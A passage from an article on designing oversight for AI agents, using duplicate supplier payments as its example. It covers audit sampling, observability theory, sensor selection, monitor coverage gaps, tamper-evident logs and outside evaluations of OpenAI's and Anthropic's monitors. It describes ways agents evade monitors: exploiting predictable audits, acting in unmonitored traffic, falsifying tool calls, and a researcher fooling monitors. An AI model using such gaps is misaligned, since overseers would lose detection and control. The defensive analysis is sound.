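| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 14% | 5% | 20 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |

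These figures hold only if the clerk recognises every duplicate. If the clerk recognises only 80% of them, a 5% audit is effectively a 4% audit, and it misses all 20 violations 44% of the time.

The agent must also be unable to predict which payments will be audited, even using everything it knows. If the company audits 5% of payments by checking every twentieth one, the agent can count them and put its duplicates in between. The company should choose the sample after the agent has made the payments, using random numbers that the agent can't access. If clerks tend to skip payments below €100 or those made in August, the agent may learn that too.

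Audits work best when each violation does limited damage and the agent is likely to repeat it. At a 5% audit rate, the clerk catches the agent on its twentieth violation, on average. If each duplicate payment costs €2,000, the agent will have paid out about €40,000 by then. An audit after the fact can't prevent a single irreversible action and has only a 5% chance of discovering it. The company can audit large payments more often, as long as the agent can't split them into smaller ones.

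### Seeing enough to intervene

An overseer who can detect a violation later may still be unable to prevent it. Supervisory control theory studies controllers that can block some of a system's events based on what they observe. Lin and Wonham's 1988 definition of observability describes what such a controller needs to see. Rohloff, Khuller and Kortsarz (2005), in *Approximating the Minimal Sensor Selection for Supervisory Control*, give a version that works as follows:

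- Let t be a permitted run so far, and σ an action that the controller can block.
- Suppose σ is possible after t but forbidden.
- Then σ must not be permitted after any other permitted run t′ that has the same trace as t.

Rules are observable if, whenever two runs look the same to the controller, the same intervention is right for both. The theory includes a theorem that a controller enforcing exactly the given rules exists if and only if three conditions hold. The rules must be observable. They must also be controllable, meaning that no event the controller can't prevent can turn permitted behaviour into forbidden behaviour. The third condition concerns which runs count as complete, and applies only if the rules make that distinction. A computer can check all three in polynomial time for deterministic models with finitely many states.

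In the version of the invoice example with credit notes, the overseer learns of every duplicate within 30 days, so the system is diagnosable. But the rule isn't observable, because at the moment of payment the overseer can't tell a duplicate, which should be blocked, from a genuine invoice, which should be allowed. If the payment software received the supplier's name and invoice number directly from the bill, it could block repeated bills in time, provided the supplier hadn't changed either.

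Yin and Lafortune show that, with a fixed set of sensors, a question about diagnosability can be converted into one about observability, so a program that tests observability can also test diagnosability. This doesn't mean that every detectable violation is preventable, as the credit notes show.

If the rules aren't observable, the controller has to enforce something stricter. There may be no single best way to do this, because two rules that a controller can enforce separately may be impossible to enforce when combined. For example, suppose bills arrive by post or by phone, and the log doesn't show which. The controller can shut down the phone line, although it can't see the calls. Consider two rules:

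- The agent may pay bills but may not accept any by phone.
- The agent may accept bills by phone but may not pay any bills.

The controller can enforce either rule alone. If the company permits everything that at least one of the rules permits, the agent is allowed to pay a posted bill but not a phoned one. The controller can't enforce this combined rule because it can't tell the two kinds of bill apart.

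*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) proposes a stronger condition that avoids this problem. It compares runs with the same trace across a fixed, larger set that includes some runs the rule forbids. Combining rules that meet the condition always gives another rule that meets it, so there is a most permissive one. However, the condition also excludes some rules that a controller could enforce.

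### Choosing the sensors

A designer who can't afford to record everything needs to know which sensors are enough. In an example from Rohloff and colleagues, a controller has to decide when to block the event α. Sensors are available for four events, and these sets are sufficient:

| Sensors | Cost |
|---|---|
| α | 7 |
| β and γ | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| γ and λ | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| β and λ | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The smallest set contains only the sensor for α, but the cheapest consists of β and λ.

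The number of possible sensor sets grows exponentially with the number of sensors. *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems* (Yoo and Lafortune, 2002) proves that finding the smallest set is NP-complete for both diagnosability and observability, so probably no polynomial-time method always finds it. Rohloff and colleagues show that even finding a set guaranteed to be close to the minimum cost is probably infeasible in general.

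This matters less for a log with 20 possible columns, because a computer can check all of the roughly one million combinations if each check is fast. For a longer list, a designer can start with every sensor, remove one at a time, and put it back if the system no longer passes. This needs only one check per sensor, because adding sensors never makes a system less diagnosable or observable. None of the remaining sensors can be removed, but the set may not be the cheapest. In the example, removing α first and then γ leaves β and λ at a cost of 6, while removing β, γ and λ leaves α at a cost of 7.

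The cheapest set also has no spare sensors, so if β or λ fails, the controller no longer receives enough information. A company that wants to tolerate the loss of any one sensor should repeat the check with each sensor removed in turn. In the example, the cheapest set that passes all of these checks is β, γ and λ, which costs 11.

#### Recording less detail

A log can sometimes record less and still be enough to detect violations. *Sensor Minimization Problems with Static or Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis*, by Cassez, Tripakis and Altisen, gives an example in which a faulty run contains both event a and event b, while each clean run contains only one of them. An observer who sees only a, or only b, can't detect the fault. An observer who gets the same signal for both events can, because two signals mean a fault. Similarly, an overseer checking for duplicate bills could receive a code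 calculated from each bill's supplier and invoice number. A repeated code would reveal a duplicate without revealing what the company bought or from whom. Finding the smallest number of distinct signals needed to detect every fault is NP-complete.

Another option is to switch sensors on only when needed. *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (Cassez and Tripakis, 2010) describes a system in which a fault always shows as event *a* followed by event *b*. An observer that watches for *a* first, then switches to *b*, can use half as much energy as one that always watches for both. If a finite automaton describes the switching rule, a computer can check in polynomial time whether the observer still detects every fault.

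Cassez and Tripakis treat the design of a sensor-switching rule as a game against an opponent who sees every choice of sensors and tries to produce a trace that fits both a faulty run and a clean one. If the observer wins, the guarantee holds even if the agent learns which sensors are on. However, computing every rule that works within a given delay can take doubly exponential time.

### Coverage

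Even a perfect monitor can't detect violations in activity it doesn't receive. If a violation is equally likely anywhere in the agent's activity, a monitor that covers 90% of the activity and catches 95% of the violations there will catch 85.5% overall. If the agent can choose to commit its violations in the other 10%, the monitor may catch none.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a rare outside attempt to measure a monitor's coverage. The monitor was an AI model that reviewed the work of OpenAI's internal agents and flagged signs of misalignment for people to check. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. They had access to the company's internal code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen OpenAI staff.

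Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that an estimated 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal agents that used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the figure was 99.2%. When the exercise began, the monitor didn't cover reinforcement learning training runs.

Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) defines "eligible" traffic as traffic that OpenAI intended to reach a monitor, although errors or heavy load could still prevent this. The 75% to 94% range covers only one interface and leaves out an internal research service whose size METR couldn't determine.

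The monitor also skipped one type of event, which METR thinks left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July. If 99.2% was eligible during that period and 10% of it wasn't reviewed, coverage was about 89%. The 10% is uncertain because OpenAI hadn't logged the data needed to calculate it. OpenAI's staff had found this gap before the exercise and closed it during the exercise.

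Bot Mutiny reports that the monitor failed on fewer than 0.2% of requests and, with a few minor exceptions, saw everything in a run that the agent saw. These estimates describe the system through 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI has told the evaluators that it has fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't checked this.

The percentage of traffic monitored helps find gaps, but it doesn't measure risk. At 99.2% coverage, one part in 125 is unmonitored. That may matter little if the unmonitored traffic comes from agents that can only read public documentation, but it would be serious if some came from an agent that can change the monitor. A coverage report should therefore list the unmonitored routes and what an agent could do on each.

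Coverage also depends on what counts as the agent's activity. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test inside Anthropic in which a METR researcher took the place of an AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It concludes that current models would find it very hard to get around the monitors as the researcher did. This conclusion relies on models writing their plans down, which newer models need to do less often.

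### Records and channels the agent doesn't control

Rein argues that developers should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure, because the agent may tamper with the evidence against it. He notes that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. But agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified some of their tool calls, so it would be a mistake to delay these precautions until models get better at hiding misbehaviour.

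A monitor built on a language model needs to treat the agent's text as untrusted input, the computer security term for data that an attacker may have written, because the text might include instructions addressed to the monitor. The software that displays a log to a human reviewer needs similar care, since an agent could format its text to look like an entry from the payment system.

Three precautions protect different parts of the record:

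- Software outside the agent's control writes each entry, so that the agent can't enter false information.
- The agent has no permission to change or delete entries, and a copy goes to a separate system.
- Each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous one. Changing an old entry then changes every later code, and anyone who kept the latest code elsewhere can see the difference.

The chain of codes shows only that nobody has changed the log's entries since they were written. It doesn't show whether an entry was true when written or whether a payment was left out. To find false or missing entries, the overseer needs a separate record, such as the bank's statement. If the statement lists 1,000 payments and the log has 992, someone should look for the other eight.

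A channel is independent if the agent can influence an entry only by changing what really happens. The bank statement is independent because it lists a payment however the agent describes it. The agent's written explanation is not independent, and neither is a separate log that copies it. Two monitors that both read the agent's summary cannot replace one that reads the bank statement. A useful test is to delete everything the agent wrote and check which violations the remaining record would still reveal.

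### When the monitor doesn't know

An alarm for broken assumptions has to detect a lack of flags as well as contradictory entries. Even if every payment is valid, the bank feed should falsely flag about one in a hundred. As long as the agent can't foresee the flags, the chance of seeing none in 500 payments is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, whatever the agent's policy. The overseer should treat 500 payments without a flag as a sign that the feed has stopped working. Planting a duplicate every day would reveal the problem sooner.

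The monitor will also return "unknown" when everything is working. The strictest default is to allow an action only if it is permitted in every run that fits the trace. With the original invoice log, this would block every payment, including the 900 genuine ones in every 1,000 invoices. Staff would probably soon find a way around the rule.

A company can instead limit how much it could lose. Suppose it allows up to €10,000 a day in payments that the monitor can't verify and holds the rest for a person to check. If every duplicate payment is discovered within 30 days, the agent can lose at most about €300,000 before the first discovery. The maximum loss is the daily limit multiplied by the delay, so if the company halves the delay, it can double the limit without increasing the maximum loss. The payment software has to enforce the limit, because the agent might ignore it.

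Holding an action isn't always safe, because delaying payroll harms employees and an agent that controls a cooling system can't simply stop. The designer should choose the fallback for each kind of action in advance and test it by switching the monitor off. If payments continue as before, the default in practice is to approve everything.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

Outsiders can rarely run these tests themselves, so they depend on what developers publish. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines monitoring that reviews agents' actions afterwards. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about this kind of monitoring, and finds that neither has published enough for outsiders to judge how well theirs works.

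Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often the monitor flags these transcripts, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of what they receive, the company acts on only about 50% of attacks.

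OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. Suppose 20 out of 100 violations are obvious and the monitor catches exactly those. If employees report ten of the obvious ones, the monitor will have caught all ten, although it detects only 20% of violations.

GovAI recommends that companies report:

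- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment,
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers,
- the share of those that the reviewers escalate,
- the time between an attack and its detection.

It also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the detection figures are uninformative. This may be the hardest recommendation to follow, because nobody has a representative collection of real attacks. The estimates also need to allow for an agent that chooses its method after learning what the monitor misses.

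A developer can also let independent evaluators work inside the company, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims for such evaluators to test. The first three are that monitors cover all internal deployments, that they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and that they are trusted. The third matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so an agent and its monitor may share the same faults.

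Inside access has limits too. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI could redact anything it considered confidential from METR's public account, and METR had no automatic right to describe what was missing. So although outsiders know that the evaluators found serious flaws, they can't fully judge how serious those flaws are.

A monitor that passes now may fail later, because newer models can be harder to monitor, as AISI found. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report such changes, design systems that remain open to oversight, and invest in fallback techniques. This means repeating the tests for the seven requirements whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change. Requirements that rely on a bank statement should hold up better than those that rely on reasoning text.

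### Costs and legal duties

Storing text is much easier than reading it. If 1,000 agents each write a million words a day, the log grows by about six gigabytes a day, or roughly a terabyte in six months. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67,000 hours to read one day's output. Audits also take time. At ten minutes per check, auditing 5% of 1,000 payments takes about eight hours, and auditing 14% takes about 23.

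Checking an agent's actions before they happen causes delay. To limit it, a company can check beforehand only the actions it can't reverse, and review the rest later.

Detailed logs create a privacy risk, because an agent that reads email and personnel files leaves copies of them in its log. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose. The company can use the check for a sufficient set of sensors to find which log columns it could drop without losing the ability to detect violations. Investigators may still need the deleted columns after an incident that nobody had included in the model.

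The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the two uses above. Companies need to check which date now applies to their system.

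An agent that only pays supplier invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act. Even for high-risk systems, the logging duty is much weaker than the requirements in the table. The Act sets no minimum detection rate or deadline for noticing a violation, and its article on logging doesn't require the log to be out of the AI system's reach. Six months of logs is enough to match payments with credit notes that arrive within 30 days, but a company that compares accounts with its suppliers once a year would need to keep them longer.
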